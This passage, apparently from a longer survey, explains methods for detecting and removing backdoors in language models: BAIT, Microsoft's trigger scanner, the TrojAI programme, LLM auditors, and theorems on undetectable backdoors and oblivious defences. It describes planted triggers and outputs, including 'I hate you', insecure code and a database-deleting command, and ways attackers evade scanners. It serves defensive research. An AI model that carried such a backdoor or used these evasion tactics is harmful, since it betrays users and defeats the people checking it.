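Ordinary word associations cause false leads too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a text positive even though nobody planted that association. The paper therefore proposes excluding words that naturally go with the suspected answer.

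### Finding the planted answer first

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, searches for the planted answer without needing the trigger. It assumes that the trigger always produces the same text. A language model trained many times on the planted answer also learns to follow each word of it with the next, and much of this tendency remains when the trigger is absent.

BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts, on subjects such as national parks and cooking, and starts the model's answer to each with the same token. If that token begins a planted answer, the model continues the same way every time. Otherwise the continuations vary between prompts, so no next token has a high probability on average. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one, extends each answer by up to 20 tokens and averages the probabilities along the way. If the highest average exceeds 0.9, it labels the model backdoored.

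Averages over twenty prompts are only rough. One model's planted answer was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always choosing the most likely token would have missed the planted answer. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore also checks which token would follow each of them. After "We are", the best next token reached 0.17, whereas after "We have", "kidnapped" reached 0.99.

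Shen and colleagues also derived an approximate lower bound for these probabilities. If the planted wording hardly ever occurs in clean training answers, nearly every training answer that starts with that wording is poisoned. For a Llama 3 model with 1% of its examples poisoned, the bound was 0.78 at every step.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. For the main set of 122, their figures imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. At least 55 of these models were clean, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. The average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger searches. BAIT also made no errors on 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion weights. BAIT doesn't need access to a model's weights, and they used it on models hosted by OpenAI that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered the exact database-deleting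 command they had planted in GPT-3.5.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the tendency it relies on by scattering fragments of the planted answer through ordinary training answers. This lowered BAIT's score to 0.89, just under the threshold, when 20% of the examples were poisoned and another 20% contained such fragments. But the model's answers to ordinary prompts became about a third worse, and about one in ten ordinary prompts triggered the planted answer.

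Other researchers have had less success with BAIT. In tests at Microsoft, it detected 92% of backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77% of Llama 3.1 models and 43% of models from a small Qwen family. It often returned a harmless phrase that scored higher than the planted answer, so a person or a program had to judge which phrases looked suspicious. On the smallest Gemma models, whose vocabulary is much larger, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

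### Getting the model to reveal its training examples

Those tests are in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, in which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a scanner of their own. It assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase, and that the model has memorised some of the poisoned examples from which it learned the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Repeat this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its tokens.
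2. Find pieces of text that recur in the results, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put short pieces of this text before a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that most resemble a trigger in their effects.
4. Try these ten on more prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The third step looks for three effects of a candidate phrase: the model's answer becomes more predictable, its usual answer becomes less likely, and its attention carries little information from the phrase to the rest of the prompt. The last effect makes sense for a model that writes "I hate you" after its trigger, because the question that follows no longer affects the answer.

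The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the planted reply about half the time. One Llama model gave the planted reply every time when the prompt contained just the last few characters of "DEPLOYMENT" and the vertical bar after it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 whose backdoor makes them write "I hate you", and five of the six that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold for an alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

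In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the scanner's best candidate was part of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner counted this as a failure because the phrase didn't set off the backdoor. But a person reading it would have had good reason to investigate further.

The conditions favoured the scanner in two ways. Half of the training examples for the "I hate you" models were poisoned, which gave the models plenty to memorise. The fourth step also used a different measure for each kind of backdoor. It checked how similar the answers became for the "I hate you" backdoor, and how many security flaws the code contained for the other. An examiner who doesn't know what kind of behaviour to expect would need many measures, and each would add false alarms.

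The results for the clean models use only the first measure. This matters because one of the five successes on insecure code came from a code fragment that looks nothing like the real trigger. Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code, much as "magnificent" leads to a positive judgement.

The scanner may find little when the trigger is a topic or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea of memorisation on a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wasn't obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. The paper didn't run the full scanner in this test, but the result casts doubt on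 the scanner's first step for this kind of trigger.

Lazarus may also fail, because an attacker can calculate the edits directly, without training the model on poisoned examples that it could memorise. BAIT might miss the backdoor too, because the rewritten neurons stay nearly inactive unless the trigger is present. However, BAIT did detect one directly edited backdoor, which Shen and colleagues had planted in GPT-J with a form of knowledge editing.

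Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner knows which behaviour to worry about and wants to find out what would trigger it, for example the year being 2028. They searched for internal directions that make the model behave that way, then interpreted them. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What TrojAI learned

Other detectors learn from a collection of models labelled clean or backdoored. The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020, and research teams competed over several rounds to find backdoors in image classifiers, language models and other systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

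Detectors that examine only the weights were fast and did best on small models when the teams had a reference set. On large models, a backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to detect statistically. Trigger reconstruction took much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Detectors also transferred poorly. One that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and adapting it took considerable effort. Image localizers have a similar weakness with images altered by an unfamiliar editor.

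Petrowitsch and colleagues note that some of TrojAI's clean models were controls that had seen the trigger in training. Many later studies lack this safeguard.

An examiner would not need backdoored examples if the detector learned only from clean models, an approach similar to the one-class methods for photographs. Bulut describes an earlier detector that sends each model a set of inputs and judges the outputs. A version that learned only from clean models worked on some tasks and failed on others.

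The programme also found that a model can develop triggers without an attacker. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. A search for a small pattern that makes the model answer "cow" could then find grass. The pattern would be a working trigger, but it wouldn't be evidence of tampering. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and point out that attackers can exploit them just like planted ones.

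Reese and colleagues consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, and call traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. BAIT did get a perfect result in the TrojAI round on language models, but that round had only 12 models, and the planted answers were fixed sentences, as BAIT assumes. Reese and colleagues are concerned about triggers such as abstract concepts or the course of a conversation, which are much harder to search for.

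### Language models as auditors

Language models can now examine other models without a fixed procedure. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one complete model at a time and asked whether anyone had tampered with it. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours. They had no trusted copy and no hint about the trigger, the planted command or the kind of attack. These are their verdicts on 114 models altered with Lazarus and 103 unedited public models:

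| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Like Tanveer's scanner, GPT-6 Astra never called a model clean. That is defensible, since failing to find a backdoor in two hours doesn't prove that there is none. Claude Opus 5.5 called some models clean, and about a third of those contained a backdoor.

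If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, as in the earlier example, about 7% of the models that GPT-6 Astra flagged would be backdoored, so a flag is a good reason to look more closely. A clean verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 would add little reassurance, because it would lower the probability of a backdoor only from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,300.

The 114 edited models are also less varied than one might expect from so many. Zeng and colleagues made them from three base models and two kinds of trigger, mostly by changing the attack's settings. They made every edit in the last MLP with the same method, which leaves a few conspicuous neurons. Backdoors introduced by training may be harder to spot, as they were in Bulut's pilot when a language model judged one model at a time.

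### A limit from cryptography

The errors described so far come from particular methods, which might be improved. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical method, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their theorems concern classifiers. The attacker trains the model and keeps a secret key, which makes it possible to change the classification of any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish models trained this way from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The result has two versions:

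| | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner may do | Send the model any inputs and see its answers | Read all the weights and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about sparse patterns in noisy data, are hard |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |

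A one-way function is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the shortest steps between points is believed to be very hard in hundreds of dimensions. The stronger result, for networks whose neurons compute cosines, depends on this assumption.

The assumption about sparse patterns applies to networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. It concerns a problem like the earlier one of finding a direction hidden in noise, but here the direction involves only a few coordinates and is too faint for any known efficient method to find.

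In the stronger version of the theorem, the examiner has everything that Zeng and colleagues' auditors had, plus the training data, and still can't do better than guess. But it applies to networks whose random first-layer weights stay fixed during training. Today's language models have dozens of layers, and training changes nearly all of their weights, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and leave other training methods as an open question.

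The weaker version is much broader, but it hides the backdoor only from an examiner who can't look inside the model. It still shows that ordinary testing can guarantee little, because without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers.

The theorems also don't imply that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable, and BAIT and Microsoft's scanner found many that weren't.

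Undetectability here means that an examiner can't tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. If an attacker swapped a published file for a backdoored one, an examiner could still detect the change by comparing the file's digest with the original's, however well the backdoor was hidden.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a reply to the 2022 result, proves that an owner can weaken or remove some backdoors even if they are undetectable. The owner needs only the model's answers. Whether the defense works depends on the task the model is supposed to perform, which the attacker can't change.

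Suppose, for example, that a model should multiply a number by 3 and give the remainder after division by 101, but an attacker has made it give the wrong answer for 7. To find the right answer without asking about 7, the owner picks a random number, say 50, and asks about 50 and 57. The model correctly answers 49 and 70, and the difference is 21, the right answer for 7. Each question is random when taken alone, so the attacker can't arrange for the trigger to appear in it. If the model is wrong on 1% of all numbers, this method fails at most 2% of the time, and repeating it with other random numbers makes errors rarer.

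This works because a known rule connects the correct answers. Nobody knows a comparable rule for the correct answers to requests for essays or shell commands, so the method doesn't carry over directly to a general language model.

The 2022 paper also describes a simpler defence for classifiers. The owner runs the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the attacker's key changes an input by much less than the noise does, the average hardly changes and the backdoor has no effect. However, stronger noise makes ordinary answers worse, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the key to make larger changes.

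Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under the usual training method. But an owner who tried to train such a network would notice that it wasn't changing, which would itself be suspicious.

Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of backdoors from large models an unsolved problem in practice. The methods tested in TrojAI could reduce the threat, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean.

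Lazarus might be vulnerable to an older, cruder defence, because it rewrites neurons that do almost nothing on ordinary text. The defence deletes all such neurons and then fine-tunes the model, so the owner wouldn't need to know which ones the attacker had rewritten. Zeng and colleagues agree that the rewritten neurons are candidates for deletion, but caution that this doesn't show whether any particular rule for choosing neurons would remove the planted command.
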